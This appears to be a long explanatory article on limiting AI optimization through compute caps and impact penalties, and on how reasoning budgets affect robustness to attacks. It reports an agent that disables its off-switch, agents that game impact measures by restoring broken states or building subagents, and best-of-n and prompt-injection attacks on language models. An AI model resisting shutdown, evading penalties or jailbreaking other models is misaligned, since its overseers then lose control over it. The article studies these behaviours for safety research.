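$$b > 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

Looking further ahead is unnecessary because the best ticket so far never gets worse, so if another draw isn't worth its price now, it won't be later.

If c = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04, or 0.8. One ticket in five beats that, so the player stops after five draws on average. The last ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the draws cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. If tickets were free, the player would keep drawing forever in search of a 1, and if they cost more than 0.5, the player wouldn't buy any.

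In the post, tickets stand for plans, and the ticket price is the cost of thinking of and evaluating one more plan. The agent is still a maximizer, since it maximizes the value of its plan minus the cost of finding it. But it behaves like a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set standard. It also behaves like a quantilizer, because the winning ticket is a random draw from the top fraction q of tickets, where q = √(2c) for a ticket price of c. In this example q is 20%, so thinking can make a harmful plan at most five times as likely.

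With a hard cap of five draws, the player would use all five, since they are free, and the best would be worth about 0.83 on average. The price gives a better result for the same average number of draws because the player stops early after a lucky ticket and continues after unlucky ones. But the price sets no maximum, and about 1% of players would need more than 20 draws.

The effect of a price also depends on the stakes. If the tickets were worth up to 100 instead of 1 and still cost 0.02 each, the player would keep drawing until one was worth at least 98, which would take 50 draws on average. The distribution of ticket values can matter even more, as the same calculation shows for three kinds of ticket at a price of 0.02.

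| Value of a ticket | Player stops at | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 3.9 | 50 |
| Heavy-tailed, with a 1 in x² chance of exceeding x | 50 | 2,500 |

In the last row, a few tickets are worth far more than the rest, so it is worth continuing to search for them. Scores under a badly specified goal may well follow the same pattern, because a plan that exploits a flaw in the scoring can score far above any plan that does what was intended. A fixed penalty on search would then allow the most search when search is most dangerous.

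The post cautions that the ticket model may not fully carry over to real agents. A real penalty would probably apply to carrying out a plan as well as choosing it, so it would favour simple, quick plans whether or not they were safe. The post also suggests a possible benefit, which is that once the penalty for further compute exceeds what the agent can gain from it, the agent's best move is to use as little as possible, which could include switching itself off.

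### A price on time

LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, a page that collects forum posts on the subject, lists a proposal from January 2019 by Linda Linsefors that puts the price on time instead of compute. Her agent maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

Here T is the time since the agent started, U(T) measures how well the world at that moment meets the goal, and λ is the penalty per hour. The agent chooses T as part of its plan, and U is bounded. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the agent never works for more than 100 hours, because beyond that the penalty would exceed the most it could gain.

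Linsefors preferred this to a fixed deadline because designers don't know in advance when extra effort will stop being worthwhile. An agent with a fixed deadline and time to spare would keep working for tiny improvements. She also preferred measuring physical time to counting computing operations, because a clock keeps running while the agent acts and while any helper it has hired works.

One commenter objected that penalising time can encourage dangerous haste. Suppose an agent's goal is a single widget and the parts take weeks to arrive. A time penalty would make it more attractive for the agent to hack nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom so that everyone at the factory works nonstop. A penalty on the agent's own compute wouldn't favour haste in the same way, since waiting for a delivery takes almost no thought.

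Another commenter pointed out that the agent still picks the best of all possible plans and finishing times, which isn't obviously mild. The time penalty is also the same for an hour of thinking on one machine as on a thousand, so it gives the agent a reason to use more machines at once.

Linsefors noted that an agent that isn't sure whether T has passed will keep acting on the chance that it hasn't, and that its behaviour may become stranger as that chance shrinks. She suggested giving the agent a bonus if a person shown the state of the world at T judges that it and any subagents have been switched off. A commenter replied that a world could look fine at T and still contain the cause of a later disaster. Linsefors didn't claim that the penalty would solve this. She expected it to limit how hard the agent exploits errors in its goal, but to do little about side effects that nobody had tried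 to specify.

### When the base distribution is already harmful

The best-of-n bound multiplies the base rate of harm by n, so it's only useful when that rate is low. If a model writes insecure code in one answer out of a hundred, the bound for n = 1,000 is ten, which is no help because a probability can't exceed one.

Showing that the base rate is low can also take a lot of compute. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million is bad, a developer would need to check about three million outputs and find no bad ones. That is 3,000 times as many outputs as a single best-of-1,000 selection uses. The result would apply only to the kinds of prompts the developer tested, and a deployed agent constantly encounters new ones.

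Sometimes the person selecting among a model's outputs wants a harmful one. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n to jailbreak models, that is, to get them to break their safety rules. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A cap on the number of draws per query only slows the attacker, who can send more queries.

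### When training has stored the search

Training can move search to a stage that a cap doesn't cover. A developer can run best-of-n many times and then train the model to imitate the winning outputs. Beirami and colleagues list several recent methods for doing this and cite the example of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, whose developers used best-of-n outputs for further training.

Suppose a developer does this with n = 1,000 and the new model imitates the winners perfectly. A single draw from the new model can be 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as one from the old model, although it uses no more tokens. If an operator also runs best-of-100 with the new model, the combined factor can reach 100,000, and a one-in-a-million output can become a one-in-ten output. The operator's token cap reflects only the factor of 100 from the operator's own sampling.

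The theorem still holds in this example, but the base distribution is now the new model's, so a harm rate measured before training is a poor guide to the model's behavior afterwards. The same applies to reinforcement learning in general, where the model tries many approaches and training reinforces the ones that score well. Limiting how long the model thinks doesn't undo that training, just as a chess player with years of practice can still pick a strong move at a glance.

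A compute penalty during training may even encourage this, because a model can save tokens by learning answers or shortcuts that it would otherwise have to work out each time. Kim and colleagues' bug-fixing model may instead have just stopped repeating itself under their length penalty. Either way, its shorter reasoning didn't make it noticeably worse at reaching its goal.

### When search has guidance

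The factor of n depends on the draws being independent. A search that learns from each step can get much further with the same compute. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries.

Beirami and colleagues analyse a version of this for language models. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n candidates for the next short block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. Suppose the model writes a 500-token answer in ten blocks of 50, with four candidates for each block. It generates 2,000 tokens in total, the same as ordinary best-of-4. But each selection can make the chosen block up to four times as likely, so a complete answer can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, compared with at most four times for ordinary best-of-4. The bound on the KL divergence also grows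 with the number of blocks, from 0.64 to 6.4.

The factor of a million is a worst case, reached only if the scoring rule favours the harmful answer at every block. To do that, the rule must score the answer's opening highly before the rest is written. In practice the advantage seems to be much smaller, since Beirami and colleagues say that blockwise selection generally matches ordinary best-of-n with about a tenth of the candidates. Still, a 2,000-token cap guarantees that the one-in-a-million output has at most a four-in-a-million chance under ordinary best-of-n, but guarantees no limit on that chance under blockwise selection.

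A model's written reasoning is closer to the guided case. A model that uses 10,000 reasoning tokens on a problem can correct a mistake, drop an approach and build on a partial result, rather than writing twenty separate 500-token answers and picking one. There is no n to put into the formula, so a cap on reasoning tokens doesn't give a known limit on how much more likely a harmful output becomes. Fewer reasoning tokens may still make such outputs less likely, but that needs to be tested on particular models.

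### When a cheap plan builds a stronger optimizer

An agent that searches very little can still cause a great deal of optimization if one of the first plans it finds is to have something else do the searching. Arbital treats this as the central difficulty of mild optimization. For example, a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car will also accept one with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme, including a plan to replace itself with a maximizer. The title of Stuart Armstrong's 2011 forum post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", makes a stronger claim than Arbital, which says only that a satisficer may accept a plan to build one.

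Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and build another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can equally approve of other ways of choosing. The shift away from satisficing can happen in small steps, without a rewrite of the whole agent. At many points in the agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one, and each time it takes the highest-ranked one, it adds optimization that nobody asked for.

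Low effort doesn't rule out building another powerful AI either. Arbital compares the problem to a person clever enough to build a powerful AI, who gets lazy and builds one because that is easier than doing the work themselves. The person's own effort stays modest, but the AI may optimize as hard as it can.

Whether the agent in the ticket model is reflectively stable depends on whether a helper's draws count against the agent's own payoff. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that the agent could be stable by default, because it is already a maximizer and is mild because thinking reduces its payoff. If each draw deducts c = 0.02, the agent expects to end up with 0.8 by searching on its own. A helper that could draw tickets without any deduction would find one worth almost 1, so the agent would gain by building the helper whenever doing so reduced its payoff by less than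 about 0.2. This advantage would disappear if the helper's draws were also deducted from the agent's payoff.

Arbital describes quantilizers as progress here because they don't treat building a maximizer as just as good as acting mildly. If building a powerful optimizer is very rare in the base distribution, it remains fairly rare after quantilizing. That would be reassuring if the base distribution were people painting cars, but it is less so for a coding agent, whose ordinary work includes writing and running search programs. An agent asked to cut a company's delivery costs might write 30 lines of code that call a standard optimization program, which then compares billions of routes and finds that the cheapest ones skip the drivers' rest breaks.

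Arbital's answer is to count the power of any optimizer the agent creates as part of the agent's own optimization. An AI that built a second AI could still qualify as mild, provided the second one was equally mild. For the delivery agent, a budget would have to cover the route search as well as the few hundred tokens used to write the code. Even then, the budget would measure only how much computing the search used, and a small search can still find routes that skip rest breaks if they are easy to find.

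## How does a compute cap differ from an impact penalty?

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for changing the world relative to some baseline. In the delivery example, it is meant to penalize the missing rest breaks themselves. The penalty applies to a plan's effects, while a compute cap limits the computation used to choose the plan. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) sum up the aim of impact penalties as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else".

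### What impact penalties measure

Designers can't list every harm in advance, and an agent whose designer forgot to mention vases may break any that stand in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would otherwise have been in. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets how much that difference matters. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase rather than break it, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

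Their measure, relative reachability, adds up the situations that the agent can no longer bring about:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

R(x;y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose an agent can stand in two places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That gives eight states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking both puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

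Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and checks how much each action changes its ability to pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

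Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each. If smashing a machine leaves 4, 10 and 7, the penalty is 9 out of 30. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, smashing the machine reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2 points.

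The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small simulated grid, probably because breaking things interferes with many goals at once. AUP also penalizes gains in ability. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would give it no reason to accept shutdown.

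Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare whole worlds. Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its task score, μ is a weight, and R compares the world in which the AI was turned on (X) with one in which a chance fault kept it off (¬X):

$$R=\max_w \big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

V_w lists the values of millions or billions of varied quantities in world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. One suggestion for getting useful work out of such an AI is to exempt the content of its messages from the penalty, but those messages could still be very dangerous.

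### Does an agent's own computing count as impact?

In the grid experiments, the impact penalty doesn't cover the physical effects of the agent's computation, because the grids contain vases and crates but not the computer that runs the agent. For a real AI system, a designer has to decide whether the penalty should cover those effects.

The *low impact* entry in Arbital points out that even an internal decision moves electrons in transistors, which has some tiny influence on everything in the future. If an impact penalty just counts the things an action affects, all actions get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the agent's choices. An AI might behave well in training, while its picture of the world is simple, but stop behaving well once it has learned enough physics to see that every action affects everything.

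Armstrong and Levinstein encountered a version of the problem when they considered KL divergence as a measure of impact. The divergence is infinite because a world without the AI is certain in one case and impossible in the other. They therefore leave the AI's own electricity use off the list of quantities, but would allow the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

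That seems a sensible compromise for computing in general. If a county's demand normally varies by several megawatts, a server that draws 1.4 kilowatts while it thinks won't show up, but an AI that took over 100 megawatts of machines for its deliberation would. The penalty would apply only when the thinking itself became a large side effect.

AUP could also penalize computing for the resources it uses. In a post describing an earlier version of the method, TurnTrout (Turner's pen name) says that putting substantial resources into one goal counts as impact because they are no longer available for other goals. An agent running on a small battery would therefore be penalized for long deliberation, while one with a practically unlimited power supply would receive almost no penalty.

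The same post treats a narrow improvement to an algorithm as having much less impact than inventing a powerful, general one, which would help with almost any goal. So under AUP, a little thinking could have a large impact if it made the agent much more capable. Both discoveries would use the same amount of a compute budget if they took the same number of tokens.

### What does "doing nothing" mean?

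An impact penalty also depends on its baseline, and the obvious baselines encourage strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent loses points when the customer eats the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt.

Measuring impact against the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

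The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues adapted, compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. An agent that saves a vase is therefore penalized once and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards.

For a physical AI, "doing nothing" is still ambiguous, because the machine may keep running. Suppose a server draws 600 watts while a model is loaded and waiting, and 1,400 watts while it computes. The agent computes for an hour and then sends one command. If the penalty counts electricity, its size for that hour depends on which version of "doing nothing" is used for comparison.

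| What "doing nothing" means | Energy charged to the thinking |
|---|---|
| Nobody turned the machine on | 1.4 kWh |
| The machine ran, but the agent didn't think | 0.8 kWh |
| The agent thought for an hour and sent no command | 0 |

Armstrong and Levinstein use the comparison in the first row, but exclude the AI's own electricity. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, which resembles the first row, but their stepwise baseline includes everything the agent did in earlier steps, so earlier thinking appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. AUP is closest to the last row, because it treats doing nothing as one of the actions the agent can choose, however long it took to choose. TurnTrout notes that a plan of only null actions has no penalty, so an agent that thought for a year without issuing a command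 would seem to incur no penalty.

The choice also determines whether the agent is penalized for the computing it uses to look for ways to reduce its impact. In the first two rows it is, and it should stop looking for a safer plan once the penalty for the extra electricity exceeds the expected improvement. In the last row it can keep looking without penalty, which is better for finding safe plans but puts no limit on the direct footprint. A designer who wants a thorough search and a limited footprint could leave computing out of the impact penalty and limit it separately.

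A hard cap can also be dangerous when doing nothing is unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An impact penalty measured against that baseline would be zero for spilling coffee in the car. If the agent reached a hard cap on the same road, it would stop acting and the car would crash.

### A quick plan and a careful plan

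Suppose an agent can complete a task in two ways. A quick plan earns a reward of 10, uses 1 unit of compute and has an impact of 8. A careful plan earns the same reward and has an impact of 1, but uses 6 units of compute, mostly to find a way to avoid the side effects. Doing nothing scores 0. Each penalty below subtracts one point per unit.

| Rule | Quick plan | Careful plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
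| Compute penalty only | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Quick |
| Impact penalty only | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Careful |
| Both penalties | 10 − 1 − 8 = 1 | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | Careful |
| Both penalties and a hard cap of 5 | 1 | Not available | Quick |

The compute penalty alone favours the quick plan, which has eight times the impact of the careful one. Adding the impact penalty makes the agent switch to the careful plan. In the last row, the impact penalty still applies, but the cap rules out the careful plan, so the agent goes back to the quick one because 1 is still better than 0.

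A stronger impact penalty doesn't make the careful plan possible again. At 1.25 points per unit of impact, the quick plan scores 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, so the capped agent does nothing. That is safe, but the task doesn't get done. An agent without the cap would carry out the careful plan, which scores 2.75.

This makes it harder to choose the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a strong penalty and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In this example, a cap creates that jump. With no compute penalty and no cap, the agent starts carrying out the careful plan once the impact penalty falls below 10 points per unit. With a cap of 5, it does nothing until the penalty falls below 1.25, and then it carries out the quick plan. *Calibrating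 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust AUP's λ automatically while the system runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Such a method can make an agent more cautious, but it can't give the agent the compute to find a better plan.

The result also depends on what the system does when the compute runs out. If it carries out the best plan found so far, it will use the quick one. If it throws away unfinished work, as happens when OpenAI's output cap cuts off a response before any visible answer, it may do nothing. A cap could also stop the careful plan partway through, which might be worse than completing either plan. Arbital's *low impact* entry describes abortable plans, which the agent designs so that someone can stop them midway with little impact. Designing such a plan probably also takes more thinking.

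Measuring impact itself takes compute. Relative reachability compares every pair of states. A 10-by-10 grid with an agent and one box has 9,900 states and about 98 million pairs, and a second, different box raises that to about 940 billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical for anything more complex than such grids. AUP takes less compute because it needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal, but it still has to look far enough ahead.

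In Turner and colleagues' shutdown test, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, with future points discounted by 0.4% per step. The agent can expect 250 points if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it waits one step and disables it then. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference, 1 point. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch now with continuing to do nothing, which leads to shutdown and a score of zero, the penalty is 250.

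In the experiments, a version of AUP without lookahead disabled the switch, while a version that planned nine steps ahead did not. The planning version also had a perfect model of the grid, so the two differed in more than the amount of computing. But Turner and colleagues report that the length of the lookahead didn't matter as long as it covered the relevant events, which suggests that cutting it shorter than that would bring the side effect back.

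Less thinking can also make a harmful plan look harmless. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI estimates its own impact by comparing the world with and without it. They note that if the AI has trouble predicting some quantity, its estimates for the two cases will tend to be closer together. They count this as an advantage, because the AI isn't penalized for accidents that nobody could foresee. Under a tight compute cap, though, it could also escape the penalty for damage it would have foreseen with more thought. The next section covers experiments on whether language models behave less safely when they have less room to reason.

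### When limited search protects the penalty

The opposing case is that more thinking also helps an agent find flaws in the impact penalty. Arbital describes an AI that paints one car pink and then tries as hard as it can to reduce its other effects to zero. It would search through "weird extremes" to improve the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and would probably find even a subtle flaw in the measure. Arbital's preferred AI would get its impact fairly low and then stop, applying mild optimization to the penalty as well as the task.

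Its *low impact* entry gives examples of what such a search could find. An AI that cures cancer might kill people to keep the world's death rate where it would have been. It might also spread across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Both plans could score well on a measure of similarity to the baseline.

Some flaws in impact penalties involve other agents. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post, argues that under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent can completely undermine any impact measure by building a subagent. The original agent can then do nothing at every step, which matches the baseline exactly, while the subagent does the work. The agent may be penalized for building the subagent, but the penalty could be small. Krakovna and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues' version compares outcomes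 at a single future moment and misses later effects, so a subagent that waited long enough before acting could escape the comparison.

Suppose the earlier example also includes a loophole plan with a reward of 10 that takes 20 units of compute to find. Its measured impact is 0, but its real impact is 50. With only an impact penalty, it scores 10 and beats the careful plan's 9. A hard compute cap between 6 and 20 rules out the loophole plan and keeps the careful plan, but a cap below 6 rules out both and leaves the quick plan.

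A compute penalty can also work, and it doesn't have to be very precise. If the penalty is p points per unit of compute, the careful plan scores 9 − 6p, the quick plan 2 − p and the loophole plan 10 − 20p. The careful plan scores highest when p is between about 0.07 and 1.4. But if a more capable model could find the loophole with 4 units of compute, no compute cap or penalty would favour the careful plan, and the designer would have to fix the measure itself.

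*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that a compute penalty might even discourage agents from escaping it. An agent could escape a badly specified penalty by moving its thinking to another machine, but the search for that escape would itself be penalized. If plenty of ordinary plans are good enough, the agent will probably pick one of those first. According to the post, this protection could fail over time, because an agent that escapes once goes back to searching without restraint. If the chance of escape were 0.1% at each step, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 steps would be about 63%.

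A tight budget does more harm than good when the first plans an agent finds tend to have large side effects and the impact measure is good enough to steer the agent towards better ones. A robot crossing a crowded workshop is a likely example, since avoiding people takes more planning than going straight ahead. A budget is more useful when ordinary plans are already fairly safe and only a long search would turn up the flaws in the measure, as is probably the case for painting a car. A designer often won't know which situation applies. Some flaws also take very little search to find, since the agents that put the vase back on the belt were simple programs on a tiny grid.

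In best-of-n sampling, a designer can limit the search for plans without limiting the evaluation of their impact, because the bound on bad outputs depends only on the number of candidates. If a system draws ten plans, one that exploits a flaw in the impact measure is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, however much compute the system uses to evaluate each plan. This separation is much harder to arrange for a model that reasons in a single stream of text, where the same tokens may propose a plan, check it for side effects and revise it.

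## What happens to safety when models get more or less room to think?

Capping a model's reasoning might remove the planning that makes a harmful action possible, or the check that would have prevented one. Researchers have looked for both effects by running the same models with different token budgets. Extra tokens usually make agents more capable and often make models harder to trick. Very small budgets can leave a model unable to answer at all, which is dangerous if it is used to monitor another system.

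### What a cap takes away

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what agents could do at increasingly large token budgets. On the institute's own hacking exercises, success rates rose steadily with the budget. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On two public sets of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

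Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared 78 hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take to do it. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These figures rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, in which a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

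AISI summarizes these results with an 80% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for a task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon is roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million. Cutting the token budget by 95% therefore shortens the horizon by about 86%.

A hard cap restrains an agent on a single task, but if the cap stays fixed, it restrains each new generation of models less. AISI estimated earlier that the time horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from 2 hours to 14 hours in about 13 months under the same cap.

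A safety test that gives an agent 2.5 million tokens will miss most of what the agent can do when a customer runs it with 50 million. This gap is widening because newer models gain more from extra compute. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Extra compute doesn't improve performance on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests this is because compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, a token cap limits hacking much more than it limits bad medical advice.

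The same cap can also be loose for one model and tight for another. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six reasoning models with budgets from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens, simulating some of the caps. Accuracy dropped substantially as the budget shrank, but models that normally reasoned briefly lost less. With the largest budget, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,844 tokens and Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 18,099, so a cap of 8,000 would fit a typical Gemini response but less than half of a typical Qwen one.

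Very loose caps on response length lose almost no correct answers. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 responses from three models reached a cap of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those had got stuck repeating themselves. Halving the cap would have lost seven correct answers. A cap this loose mainly saves the energy a stuck model would waste.

With several agents, the effect of a cap also depends on which tokens it covers. *TeamGym* (2026) set separate limits on agents' private notes and on the messages they sent each other. Raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the teams' success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, with no further gain at 256. Changing the limit on private notes made less difference.

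### More thinking makes models harder to trick

The main evidence that thinking improves safety comes from attacks on models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them specifically against the attacks.

Many of the tests used arithmetic, because it's easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled the space between the markers with examples of the wrong behaviour. Its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, however many examples the attacker used. Another test hid instructions in a web page the model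 was reading, and more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning compute, without knowing which level they faced. Zaremba and colleagues then tested the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
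|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but resistance did not rise steadily above it. Levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts, and the top three levels were almost equally resistant to reused prompts. Even at the highest level, a person needed only about 23 attempts to succeed.

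In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models. When a model reached its reasoning budget, they ended the reasoning and asked for a final answer. When it began to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its data about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success at protecting a secret in its own instructions rose from about 60% to 80%.

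Wu and colleagues attribute the models' improved resistance to planted instructions mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. A model with more room to reason is more likely to notice that this rule applies. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

If thinking protects a model, an attacker has a reason to make it think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that does this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. An operator who sets a very small thinking budget may produce some of the same effect. A monitor can detect the attack by flagging responses with unusually little reasoning.

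More thinking didn't help much when the rule was unclear. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues let the attacker reword a harmful request until it looked innocent, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. They think this was mostly a grading problem, because an answer to the innocent version may not break any rule.

The results for direct harmful requests were also flat. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether Wu and colleagues allowed 100 reasoning tokens or 16,000, so even a very tight cap didn't make the model less willing to help with something harmful. The test measured only whether the model complied, though, and a cap might still have made its help less useful.

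### When more thinking does harm

Some attacks work only if the model thinks. One attack tried to make o1-mini answer with seven times the right answer, which requires finding the right answer and then multiplying it. With very little compute, the attack failed, apparently because o1-mini couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. The attack's success rate rose as the model got more compute, then fell towards zero once the model had enough to resist.

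Long reasoning is also a risk if other people can read it. Suppose each reasoning token has at least a chance p of being harmful, for instance by revealing a password. Wu and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one such token in a chain of L tokens is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something, a chain of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of doing so, and a chain of 16,000 has about an 80% chance.

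The experiments showed the same trend. When the reasoning was judged instead of the final answer, R1-Qwen-14B's rate of resisting planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the drop ranged from 20% to 40% across models.

These results probably overstate the danger in most deployments. The test counts forbidden text anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, even if the model later rejects it. A rejected draft does no harm if the attacker wants the model to send an email, though it is already a leak if the attacker wants a password. The formula also assumes that the risk never drops below p, but a model that has recognized an attack may be much safer from then on. Adding "Wait" may also affect the results, since it makes models keep writing after they would normally stop.

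Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk, because many models now call tools while they reason. A tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, whatever the model concludes later. A larger reasoning budget therefore also gives these models more room to act.

### Budgets too small for an answer

A tight cap on a model's room to think can make it look dangerous when it has only failed to finish. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models play a game in which each agent picks one of several options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and an agent can find out which only if a teammate pays to look and then warns it. In the standard game, the unsafe option always has the highest value, but the agents aren't told this.

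OpenThinker3-7B, a small reasoning model, was scored as making the unsafe choice 99.5% of the time with a cap of 4,098 tokens per stage and 70.5% of the time with a cap of 32,768. This drop may overstate the gain in safety, because when an agent gives no usable final choice, the scoring software fills in the option with the highest value, which counts as unsafe. Only 3.8% of agents gave usable replies at every stage under the smaller cap, compared with 55.9% under the larger one.

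Nearly all of the 29-point drop could therefore be a formatting effect. If every agent with an unusable reply lacked a final choice, those agents would account for 44.1 points of the 70.5% unsafe rate under the larger cap. The other 26.4 points would come from agents that did make a choice, and 47% of their choices would be unsafe. If agents that made a choice under the smaller cap had also chosen unsafely 47% of the time, the unsafe rate there would have been 98%. The larger cap would then have lowered the rate by 27.5 points just by letting more agents finish.

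Thinking may have helped too, because on the same assumption about 87% of the few choices completed under the smaller cap were unsafe. But those choices probably came from the easiest or shortest cases, so the comparison is weak. Even 47% is almost twice the 25% expected from choosing at random. If some agents with unusable replies made a final choice, the true figure is higher.

The result for another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, is easier to interpret because it still made mostly unsafe choices when it had room to finish. With the larger cap, its usable replies rose from 13.7% to 91.3%, but its unsafe choices fell only from 100% to 93.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from OpenAI, made no unsafe choices in the standard game with the 4,098-token cap.

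Truncation affects ordinary tests in the same way. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the response cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of responses with no readable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%. Nearly all the failures under the smaller cap were responses it had cut off.

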